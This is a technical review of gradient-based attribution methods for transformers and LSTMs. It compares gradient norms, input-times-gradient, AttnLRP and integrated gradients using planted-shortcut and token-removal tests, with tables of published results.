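Input-times-gradient scores add up to twice the output for the function x₁x₂ and to zero for x₁/x₂. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves both results for a broad class of functions. Layer normalisation behaves like the division and attention partly like the multiplication, so a transformer contains some steps that make the scores cancel out and others that inflate their total.

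For attention, Ali and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 gives the error exactly. If the token vectors and matching scores have mean zero under the attention weights, the input scores add up to the output scores plus an extra term:

2 × Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ.

Here Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors under the weights for position j. It is expected to be non-zero in practice, since the matching scores are computed from the vectors. The extra term can be positive or negative, so it can overstate the contribution of some attention operations to the prediction and understate that of others.

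Tests of the overall effect used two transformers, one trained to classify film-review sentences and the other trained on images of digits. In both, the sum of the input-times-gradient scores was far from the output, and for the digits the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output.

### Holding the denominator fixed

Ali and colleagues propose a fix that changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. It treats √(Var[x] + ε) and the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, which makes layer normalisation and attention linear for that calculation. The analyst then multiplies the modified gradient by the input as before. In code, the fix requires a "detach" call in each of these places, and it makes the computation slightly faster.

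In the example above, fixing the denominator at 5 turns f into x₁/5. The gradient becomes (0.2, 0), and its dot product with x becomes 0.6. This equals the whole output, which is also how much the output falls when ε is present and x goes to zero.

The modified gradient with respect to x₂ is zero, but raising x₂ lowers the output at a rate of 0.096. The repair therefore measures contribution better but no longer measures sensitivity accurately. It also describes removing a vector while keeping its standard deviation, which nobody can do in the real model.

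Ali and colleagues tested the scores on seven text-classification datasets. They replaced every token with the "unknown word" token, restored the original tokens in order of their scores, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for four of the datasets, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Random | Input-times-gradient | Attention fixed | Normalisation fixed | Both fixed |
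|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Emotion in tweets | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |

Repairing both attention and layer normalisation beat ordinary input-times-gradient on all seven datasets, and most of the gain came from the normalisation repair. Repairing attention alone made the result slightly worse on IMDB. A second test removed the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and measured the resulting error in the logits. The repairs again helped on every text dataset, reducing the error from 2.10 to 1.56 on SST-2.

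These results are limited evidence about the raw gradient for two reasons. The comparison includes several methods based on attention weights but no gradient norm, so it can't show whether the repaired product is better than leaving out the multiplication. Ordinary input-times-gradient also did far better than random scores on all seven datasets, so the cancellation was not complete enough to destroy the ranking, whichever vector was used as the input.

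### Later repairs and their gains

Ali and colleagues' rules belong to a family called layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods start with the output and pass it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among its inputs. Arras and colleagues prove that the main versions for transformers are equivalent to input-times-gradient with a modified backward pass.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the fixed denominator but justifies it differently. The fixed-denominator rule follows from a Taylor expansion of layer normalisation around zero. An expansion around the actual input would assign nearly all of the score to a constant term and almost none to the input. Unlike Ali and colleagues, AttnLRP splits the score equally between each attention weight and the token vector it multiplies, which avoids the double counting and still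 credits the tokens that determined the weights.

"AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" tested attribution methods on Llama 2-7b by replacing tokens in order of importance, first from most to least important and then in reverse, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On IMDB reviews, input-times-gradient scored 0.12, barely above the −0.01 for random scores, while Ali and colleagues' rules scored 1.72 and AttnLRP scored 2.50. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia text, input-times-gradient scored 0.18, Ali and colleagues' rules 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93, compared with −0.07 for random scores. Integrated gradients scored between input-times-gradient and Ali and colleagues' rules on both tasks, with 1.23 on IMDB and 4.05 on Wikipedia.

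Holding the denominator fixed is not always enough. In a question-answering test on Mixtral 8x7b, the top-scored token lay in the correct answer 56% of the time with input-times-gradient, 50% with Ali and colleagues' rules, and 96% with AttnLRP. Mixtral sends each token through a selection of sub-networks, which adds multiplications and another set of weights, and the older rules don't handle these well. The test assumes that the model relied on the answer itself, which the paper acknowledges is not entirely accurate.

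*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules to attribution patching. It compares the estimates with the results of true activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts that test whether a model can work out who received an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with ordinary gradients to 0.956 with modified ones. Gains were smaller for attention outputs. The cancellation cannot directly explain the original failure, because attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations, and the gradient need not be perpendicular to that difference. *RelP* also changes the rules for several other non-linear steps, so we can't tell from the correlation which change was responsible.

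LibraGrad makes much the same changes for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Mehri and colleagues removed the highest-scored patches first and measured the average drop in accuracy across four image datasets. Repairing the gradient improved input-times-gradient only from 37.0 to 38.1, compared with 26.9 for random scores, and made the result worse on a set of medical X-rays. The same repair raised FullGrad+, which adds up input-times-gradient scores from every layer and scores for the network's constant terms, from 48.1 to 62.8. In these models, the repaired gradient at the input layer alone was evidently still a poor guide to which patches mattered.

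In all four cases, the people who designed the repair also ran the comparison. Their gains on text are probably too large for this to explain, but it is a reason to give weight to the exceptions they report.

### Is the multiplication at fault?

These repairs all keep a multiplication and change the gradient, so their success suggests that multiplying is not the main problem. Arras and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tested the gradient norm, the dot product and AttnLRP on the same sentences, and measured how often the two top-scored tokens included the subject of the verb whose form the model had to predict.

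| Method | BERT-base | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0% | 24.1% |
| Gradient norm | 77.5% | 28.3% |
| Dot product, ordinary gradient | 29.2% | 36.5% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 88.4% |

On BERT, multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input lowered the success rate by 48 percentage points compared with the gradient norm. Modifying the gradient before multiplying only brought the success rate back to that of the gradient norm, so the norm alone would have been enough for ranking on this model. On Llama, the gradient norm was close to chance, so the ordinary gradient was a poor guide with or without the multiplication. AttnLRP did far better than both the gradient norm and input-times-gradient.

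The results across models don't fit the cancellation argument neatly. The cancellation is exact at BERT's input and only partial in pre-normalisation models, so the dot product should do worst on BERT. But it did more than three times as well as chance on BERT, while on GPT-2 small, a pre-normalisation model, it got 26.2%, compared with 27.7% for random scores. Some of this mismatch may depend on which vector was used as BERT's input. But the near-random angles between embeddings and gradients, and the noise that builds up in the gradients of deep networks, could also ruin a dot product without any normalisation.

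None of these comparisons includes the norm of the modified gradient on its own, not multiplied by the input. If that score matched AttnLRP on Llama, the improvement would come entirely from the repaired backward pass, and multiplying by the input would add nothing to the ranking. If it fell well short, the multiplication would be adding information that the modified gradient lacks. Computing AttnLRP already produces the modified gradient, so this control would need no extra pass through the model.

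## Tests with planted shortcuts

The subject-verb comparison assumes that a model relies on a verb's subject to choose the verb's form. This is likely, but nobody can confirm it by inspecting the network. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial token pattern to the training data, make it determine the label, and check that the trained model relies on it. They then know which tokens a faithful attribution method should rank first.

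Bastings and colleagues used planted shortcuts to compare the gradient norm, the gradient mean and the dot product on two kinds of text classifier. Earlier researchers had evaluated methods against substitutes for ground truth, such as human reasoning or changes in predicted probability, and had disagreed about which methods to recommend.

### Making a model depend on a known token

They started from three English datasets with two labels each. SST2 contains short passages from film reviews, IMDB contains whole reviews, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They planted three kinds of shortcut in each dataset:

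- **Single token:** the text contains one of two special tokens, and the label depends on which one it is.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both special tokens, and the one that comes first determines the label.

To make each synthetic example, the researchers took a random text from the dataset, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions, and assigned the label the shortcut required, regardless of what the text said. The two tokens of a pair were at most 50 tokens apart. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. In a 2022 blog post about the experiment, co-authors Katja Filippova and Sebastian Ebert give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", where "zeroa" and "onea" are tokens added to the vocabulary and their order makes the label negative. For the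 two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one special token into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so a model could not succeed by relying on either token alone.

Two checks support the claim that the models used the shortcuts. On test sets where every text contained a shortcut, the trained models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Planting the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on the unmodified test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

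A shortcut token might have little effect in a text whose original words already point to the same label. To address this, Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

They measured precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks in the top place for a single token or the top two places for a pair. Mean rank is how far down the list one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens, so the best value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other thirteenth, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 13.

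### Opposite results on BERT and the LSTM

The BERT model had 12 layers and 109 million parameters. The other model, a bidirectional LSTM, had one recurrent layer and about 5.5 million parameters. The table shows the precision of each method. The gradient norm is the L2 norm, and the random control is for the LSTM only.

| Dataset and shortcut | Random | BERT, gradient norm | BERT, gradient mean | BERT, dot product | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient mean | LSTM, dot product |
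|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
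| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

On BERT, the gradient norm's precision was at least 0.4 higher than the dot product's in all nine settings, and it was 0.99 or higher in seven of them. Its mean rank rounded to the best possible value in all nine, so its errors were small. The L1 and L2 norms gave the same results.

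On the LSTM, the dot product did better than the gradient norm in seven settings, tied in one and did worse in one. It ranked the single planted token first every time. The gradient norm also did well on single tokens in film reviews, but its precision on pairs was close to 0.5. A method scores 0.5 if it ranks one planted token at the top and misses the other. In the ordered-pair setting on IMDB, the lower-ranked planted token was 50th on average with the gradient norm and 24th with the dot product.

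The LSTM results also show why a test needs both precision and mean rank, and more than one kind of shortcut. On Toxicity, the gradient norm's precision for single tokens was 0.37, but its mean rank was 2, so the planted token was usually very close to the top. The dot product was perfect on single tokens, but for IMDB's token in context its mean rank was 212, worse than random scores (161) and the gradient norm (22).

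Changing how the gradient was reduced to a single number had about as large an effect as multiplying by the embedding. On BERT, precision was at least 0.87 with the norm but between 0.34 and 0.46 with the signed mean, whether the gradients were computed from logits or probabilities. Researchers who tested only the mean could reasonably conclude that raw gradients fail on BERT.

The gradient norm, which needs only one backward pass, also beat LIME, a much slower method. LIME masks random subsets of tokens, runs the model on each masked copy, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the scores. With 3,000 masked copies of each text and the "unknown word" token as the mask, LIME nearly always ranked BERT's single planted tokens first, but its precision on pairs was between 0.59 and 0.88.

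### The dot product often put the planted token last

The dot product did badly on BERT, but its scores were far from random. On SST2's single-token shortcut, it ranked the planted token first in 29% of texts, about five times the rate for random scores, yet the token's mean rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% of texts must therefore have been about (17 − 0.29)/0.71, or 23.5. These texts average around 21 tokens with the LSTM's tokenizer and somewhat more with BERT's, which splits some words into fragments, so when the planted token was not ranked first, it was usually near the bottom of the list.

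The same calculation for IMDB gives an average rank of about 257 when the token was not first, in reviews that average around 240 tokens for the LSTM. The pattern is less clear on Toxicity. These figures are estimates from rounded averages, not published results, but they suggest that the dot product gave the planted token one of the largest scores in magnitude in the text, often with the wrong sign. "Eastwood" fits this pattern because it had the highest gradient norm and the lowest dot product in the earlier example.

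If this is right, ranking BERT's tokens by the absolute value of the dot product would have produced much higher precision on single tokens, and part of the gap between the two methods comes from the signs. The dot product would still be a poor measure of contribution. *Components and Features*, the documentation for the Learning Interpretability Tool from Google's PAIR research group, says that a negative score suggests the prediction would be stronger without the token. In this experiment, the planted token determined the prediction, so a strongly negative score for it is badly wrong.

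The gradient's length seems to have identified the important token, while the angle between the gradient and the embedding mostly added an unreliable sign. This would happen if the angles were nearly random, or if the dot product used only BERT's word embedding. Such a product doesn't measure the word's own contribution.

### Why the two models might differ

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That could explain why the gradient norm did better on BERT than on the LSTM, but not why the dot product did worse, because both scores use the same gradient. Residual connections alone also don't make the gradient norm reliable, since Llama-3.2-1B has them and the gradient norm still scored close to chance on it in the subject-verb test. BERT and the LSTM also differ in depth, size, pretraining and attention, so comparing them can't isolate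 one cause.

Layer normalisation at the input is a more plausible explanation for the dot product's failure. If it makes BERT's output independent of the input's scale, integrated gradients from zero should rank tokens exactly as the dot product does. On BERT, the two methods had the same precision to two decimal places in all nine settings, and their mean ranks differed by at most 1. On the LSTM, which lacks this step, they often differed. For example, on the token-in-context shortcut in Toxicity, the dot product scored 0.68 and integrated gradients from zero scored 0.95.

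Comparing logits with probabilities supports the same conclusion. When integrated gradients explains a probability p instead of its logit, the gradient at each point along the path is multiplied by p(1 − p). If the output changes along the path, these weights change too, so logits and probabilities can give different rankings. On SST2's ordered pairs, the LSTM with a zero reference had a precision of 0.83 for logits and 0.68 for probabilities. On SST2's single tokens, BERT with a mask token as the reference had 0.71 and 0.48. With a zero reference, BERT had identical precision for logits and probabilities everywhere, as we would expect if its output stayed constant across almost all the sampled points.

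The results don't fit a coding error that reused one gradient along the whole path. Such an error would make the dot product and integrated gradients agree when the path starts from zero, as they did. But it would also make the results for logits and probabilities agree when the path starts from the mask reference, and they did not.

The gradient-mean results suggest that BERT's gradients were taken before the first layer normalisation. With two classes, logits and probabilities should rank tokens identically by gradient mean, but on BERT their precisions differed slightly, for instance 0.38 and 0.34 for IMDB's token in context. Rounding error could cause this difference, and just before a layer normalisation, rounding error alone determines the gradient mean.

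The logit and probability versions had the same precision in every setting, which fits this account less well. If the dot products had also cancelled down to rounding error, the two versions should have differed slightly. Something larger than rounding error must have survived, perhaps a remainder from the constant ε.

All of this is inference from the published tables. The paper describes the input as token embeddings from a trainable layer, without specifying whether BERT's position and segment vectors were included. The Learning Interpretability Tool, which hosts the demonstration, doesn't resolve this either, because PAIR leaves the gradient computation to each model's own code. Bastings and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could recompute the dot product on the output of BERT's first normalisation. A large rise in precision would suggest that the cancellation was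 responsible, while little change would suggest near-random angles.

### The reference input matters too

Integrated gradients did better on BERT when the reference was a mask token. With logits, its precision on single tokens rose from 0.29 to 0.71 on SST2, from 0.59 to 0.99 on IMDB and from 0.41 to about 0.70 on Toxicity. Its precision did not rise in two of the six pair settings, and it stayed well below the gradient norm's in every pair setting.

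This improvement suggests that zero was a poor reference for BERT, and that multiplying by the difference between input and reference is not always harmful. But a real token can be a worse reference than zero. With BERT's padding token, which fills unused space after a text, precision on SST2's ordered pairs was 0.14, compared with 0.31 with zero and 0.71 with the mask. The number of steps hardly mattered. For BERT, increasing it from 100 to 1,000 made a noticeable difference only on the token-in-context shortcuts, when explaining probabilities with the mask as reference.

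The experiment doesn't include the one-step version, which multiplies the gradient at the real input by the difference between each embedding and the mask's embedding. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new reference and how much came from averaging gradients along a path that no longer ran through rescaled copies of the input.

### Whether new tokens favour one method

BERT learned its ordinary embeddings from a huge amount of text, but it learned the shortcut tokens' embeddings only during fine-tuning on the labelled dataset. This difference could affect either method.

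The new embeddings might help the dot product, because training shaped them mainly through examples in which the shortcut determined the label. Their directions may therefore be more closely related to the gradient of that label than an ordinary word's would be. This may partly explain the LSTM's perfect results on single tokens. On BERT, the dot product failed despite any such advantage.

The length of the embeddings could give the gradient norm an advantage. Because of layer normalisation, tokens with short vectors tend to get long gradients. If the new embeddings stayed shorter than the pretrained ones, the planted tokens would rank high by gradient norm partly because they were new.

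Ordinary texts that contain only one token from an ordered pair can test this, because the token does not determine the label there. If the gradient norm still ranked that token first, the high precision would partly reflect the token's novelty. Bastings and colleagues measured precision only on texts with a complete shortcut, so their results don't rule this out. They note that existing tokens can also serve as shortcuts if the training data contains no counterexamples, so another test would be to plant words the model already knows.

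### Planting "dragon" and "lizard"

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted two existing words, chosen because they are rare and carry no sentiment. They added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of SST's training examples. After fine-tuning BERT, they counted how often the planted word received the highest score. It did so 12.1% of the time with the raw gradient and 13.5% with integrated gradients.

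Bastings and colleagues attribute these very low figures to Pezeshkpour and colleagues' use of signed means to aggregate scores, but this can be only part of the explanation. In Bastings and colleagues' own experiment, the gradient mean put SST2's single planted token first in 41% to 43% of texts, more than three times as often as in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test. For integrated gradients, the mean ranks tokens the same way as the usual sum, so using the mean can't explain the gap between 13.5% and the 29% to 81% that Bastings and colleagues found on the same type of shortcut.

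The way the labels were assigned may also explain part of the gap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the planted word to match each review's existing label, so "dragon" appeared in reviews that were already positive. A model could classify most of these reviews from words such as "charming" and use "dragon" only as extra evidence. If so, ranking "charming" first would be faithful to the model, but the test would count it as an error. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning labels unrelated to the rest of the text.

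In another experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied a naturally occurring shortcut, the numerical ratings in some IMDB reviews. They confirmed that the ratings mattered by subtracting each one from 10, which changed the predicted label in 34% of test reviews. The raw gradient ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scored tokens in 64% of reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%. These results show that a poor way of aggregating gradients can still find a real shortcut fairly often, but the comparison includes neither the gradient norm nor the dot product.

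### Adding and subtracting numbers

Some of the best evidence for input-times-gradient comes from recurrent networks trained on arithmetic. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to read a sequence containing two relevant numbers and output their sum or difference. The right explanation is clear for these tasks because each number contributes its own value to a sum, while in a difference the second number contributes the negative of its value.

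For addition, the correlation between each number and its input-times-gradient score was above 0.999. For subtraction, the correlations were 0.979 for the first number and −0.988 for the second, and the two numbers received about 98% of the total score. One of the competing methods, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, had correlations of 0.031 and −0.084 on the same task.

Subtraction is a harder test than addition because the network has to keep track of which number came first. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that four methods passed on addition, including one that removes each input and measures the change in the output. Only input-times-gradient and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation passed on subtraction. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* suggests that removal failed because the network was always given two numbers during training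 and responded unpredictably when one was missing.

These results confirm that the dot product can measure contribution accurately in an LSTM, but they can't show that it is better than the gradient norm. If a network has learned a − b exactly, its derivatives are 1 and −1 whatever the numbers are. The gradient norm then gives both numbers a constant score, which correctly describes the network's sensitivity but has no correlation with their values. The task is also linear, so the approximation behind the dot product is exact. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* accordingly treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

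### How far the results extend

Bastings and colleagues computed each result from a single saved model and a single run, so small differences in their tables may be due to chance. The main result is less likely to be due to chance, because the gradient norm won by a wide margin on all nine separately trained BERT models, one for each combination of three datasets and three shortcuts.

The larger uncertainty is whether these results hold for other kinds of importance. In these tests, one or two tokens decide the label and the rest are nearly irrelevant. An ordinary sentiment prediction may depend on many words, some supporting the label and others counting against it. A method that reliably ranks a decisive token first may not rank a dozen moderately important words correctly, and the gradient norm can't show which of them count against the prediction. All the tasks were also English classification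 with two labels, and Bastings and colleagues warn that results could change with the model's size or depth.

The experiment covered only two architectures, too few to support a rule about every model that isn't an LSTM. Yet PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text* tells readers not to rely too much on the dot product for a small sentiment classifier because the classifier is not an LSTM. The tutorial supports this with a sentence for which the dot product's scores had opposite signs from the other methods' scores, which fits the estimates for BERT above.

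The gap is widest for decoder models, such as the Llama family, which generate text one token at a time. The same toolkit offers the gradient norm and the dot product for Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. A Google tutorial on debugging Gemma uses a simple gradient method, which it justifies partly by the method's performance in classification, and calls the dot product "more advanced".

No published planted-token test appears to compare the gradient norm with the dot product on a decoder model. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses attribution scores to detect shortcuts in text classification, but it compares a new method based on attention heads with integrated gradients and LIME, and does not test the gradient norm or the dot product.

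## Token-removal tests on text classifiers

Researchers can compare attribution methods on an ordinary classifier, with no planted tokens, by removing the tokens that each method scores highest and measuring how much the output changes. The main studies of this kind appeared between 2020 and 2023 and mostly used BERT-type models and LSTMs, which are far smaller than current language models.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

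Zaman and Belinkov use two standard measures from a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Both measure how far the model's probability for a class drops from its value on the full text. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the top-scored tokens, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens. A good attribution method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the text "a dull film with good music". One attribution method scores "dull" highest and another scores "film" highest.

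| Top-scored token | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The first method does better on both measures. The result also depends on how many tokens the tester removes, so Zaman and Belinkov average the results from removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

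In principle, comprehensiveness should favour the dot product over the gradient norm. Removing "good" from this review would make "negative" more probable, so a method scores best when it removes only the tokens that support the prediction. A score can identify those tokens only if it is signed and its signs are correct.

### Why removing tokens can mislead

The main flaw in these tests is that removing tokens produces text unlike anything in the training data. If the probability falls, the missing tokens may have been important, or the model may be reacting to a strange input.

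Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found direct evidence of this problem in RoBERTa, a model with the same design as BERT. They replaced every token in a text with the mask token, which left the model with only the text's length. A sensible classifier should still do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class, but RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. RoBERTa's pretraining includes masks, but only on a small share of each text, while a removal test may mask up to the whole text. The model can also lose its ability to handle masks during fine-tuning.

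Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tested how often comprehensiveness and sufficiency rate a real attribution method as more faithful than random scores for the same text. Across five methods and four datasets, the real method was rated higher in 39% of comparisons on comprehensiveness and 35% on sufficiency. For input-times-gradient alone, the figures were 36% and 30%. Ties may account for part of the shortfall from 50%. In the paper's version, comprehensiveness is zero whenever removing tokens does not lower the probability, so the real method can tie with random scores, which counts against it. Even so, a small difference between two methods on these measures means little.

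Zhao and Aletras got better results with a softer form of removal, which randomly sets numbers in each token's embedding to zero, in proportion to the token's score. The rates rose to 53% for comprehensiveness and 46% for sufficiency. Zhao and Aletras did not test the raw gradient.

### Three kinds of classifier

The broadest of these comparisons comes from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. Each model learned three tasks:

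- **e-SNLI:** decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another.
- **Movie reviews:** judge the sentiment of reviews that average 835 tokens.
- **Tweets:** judge the sentiment of short posts.

The study measured five properties of each attribution method. A removal test measured faithfulness. Human agreement is how well the scores match the words that people had marked as important. Confidence indication is how well the differences between a text's scores for different classes predict the model's confidence. The last two properties are types of consistency, which is whether the scores are similar when the model's internal activity is similar. One compares two models given the same text, and the other compares two texts given to the same model.

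The removal test masks tokens in steps of 10%, from the highest-scored to the lowest, and tracks the model's performance. The table gives the area under the performance curve, averaged over five training runs. A lower area is better, because performance should fall quickly when the important tokens are masked first.

| Model and dataset | Gradient, L2 | Gradient, mean | Input-times-gradient, L2 | Input-times-gradient, mean |
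|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 38.0 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 57.0 |
| BERT, movie reviews | 49.1 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 64.5 |
| BERT, tweets | 39.3 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 55.5 |
| Convolutional, e-SNLI | 34.2 | 34.3 | 31.6 | 47.1 |
| Convolutional, movie reviews | 49.0 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 62.1 |
| Convolutional, tweets | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.9 | 64.5 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 49.5 |
| LSTM, movie reviews | 36.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 43.6 |
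| LSTM, tweets | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 48.7 |

The last two columns are the product norm and, in effect, the dot product. The product norm did slightly better than the gradient norm in six of the nine settings, but the two were never more than 2.6 points apart, and results often varied by that much between training runs. We would expect such small gaps if the two norms rank tokens in nearly the same order.

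The dot product did worse than the gradient norm in all nine settings, by 7 to 29 points. On BERT, it did no better than the random control for e-SNLI and tweets, where the control scored 56.1 and 56.5. For movie reviews, even the gradient norm did no better than the control, which scored 49.3. That dataset has only 199 test reviews, and many exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so its results are weak evidence about any of the methods.

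The LSTM results conflict with the planted-shortcut tests, where the dot product usually beat the gradient norm on LSTMs. The dot product's sign can't explain the conflict, since separating supporting tokens from opposing ones should improve a method's score on a removal test. The dot product may be better at ranking one decisive token than at ordering every token in a text.

The ranking is much the same when scores are averaged over all five properties. For BERT on e-SNLI, the gradient norm scored 0.78 out of 1, the product norm 0.80 and the dot product 0.36. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods with L2 aggregation are the best overall.

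The dot product did well on one property, predicting the convolutional network's confidence much more accurately than the gradient norm did. With the data balanced so that unconfident predictions counted equally, the average error was 0.153 for the dot product and 0.225 for the gradient norm on e-SNLI, 0.071 and 0.161 on movie reviews, and 0.135 and 0.248 on tweets. The network's structure may explain the difference. It consists of linear steps, units that either pass a value on or output zero, and a step that picks the largest value, so it is linear near any input. The dot products of all the tokens therefore add up to the logit, apart from a part due to the network's constant terms, and the differences between the totals for different classes track the model's confidence. On BERT, where layer normalisation and attention stop the dot products from adding up this way, the errors of the two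 methods differed by less than 0.02.

So the dot product can carry information about the total output and still rank individual tokens poorly. Measuring how strongly the whole text supports a class is a different task from finding the most important word.

### Natural language inference with two multilingual models

Zaman and Belinkov ran removal tests on multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual model based on RoBERTa. They trained three copies of each to judge whether one English sentence follows from another. The table shows their results when the methods explain the score of the predicted class.

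| Token score | Comprehensiveness, multilingual BERT | Comprehensiveness, XLM-R | Comprehensiveness, average | Sufficiency, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.313 | 0.319 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Mean of absolute gradients | 0.301 | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.259 |
| Product norm | 0.314 | 0.316 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Dot product | 0.266 | 0.323 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.256 | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
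| Length of the embedding | 0.294 | 0.328 | 0.311 | 0.321 |

The gradient norm tied for the highest average comprehensiveness of the 13 methods tested. L2 aggregation beat the mean on comprehensiveness for every method that needs aggregation, but neither was consistently better on sufficiency. The advantage of L2 also depended on which output the methods explained. When they explained the training loss instead, the dot product's comprehensiveness (0.307) was slightly higher than the gradient norm's (0.301).

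Most of these differences are too small to trust. The standard deviation across all the methods was 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, and repeated training runs of the same model often varied by as much. Zaman and Belinkov argue that noise from unfamiliar inputs hides the real differences between methods.

The last row of the table supports their view. The length of a token's embedding doesn't depend on the prediction or on anything the model does after looking up the token, so it can't be a faithful explanation. Yet its comprehensiveness was close to the gradient norm's on average and higher on XLM-R. This may be because informative words tend to have embeddings of a different length from common ones, so ranking by length picks out words that matter in most sentences.

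Embedding length also did well in Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of English sentences with their translations. The average correlation was 0.72 for the product norm, 0.70 for embedding length and 0.57 for the gradient norm. The product norm is roughly the gradient norm multiplied by embedding length, so much of its lead may come from embedding length, which is a property of the words themselves. If so, the lead is poor evidence that multiplying by the input makes an explanation more faithful.

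The average also combines different results for the two models. The dot product's comprehensiveness was 0.047 lower than the gradient norm's on multilingual BERT, more than twice the variation between training runs, but the two scores were about equal on XLM-R.

### Removing tokens and retraining

One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on the texts with tokens removed. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted this approach from a test for image models. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in every text, trained a new model on the masked texts and measured its performance. They then used the new model to recompute the scores, masked another 10%, and repeated the process until every token was masked.

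Recomputing the scores after each round accounts for redundant words. If a review contains both "great" and "liked", a model may need only one of them. After the first round masks "great", the new model can rely on "liked", and a faithful method should then rank "liked" highly. Without recomputed scores, performance would stay high and the method would look worse than it is.

The summary score compares each method with random masking. It is 0 if the method lowers performance no faster than random masking, and 100 if it immediately lowers performance to the level for fully masked text. The gradients are with respect to the one-hot code, so input-times-gradient is the dot product and the gradient score is an L2 norm over the whole vocabulary. The table shows averages over five training runs.

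| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, dot product | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia (health records) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 8.8 |
| Diabetes (health records) | 57.4 | 33.7 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.1 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 7.6 | 28.0 | 26.1 | 18.6 |
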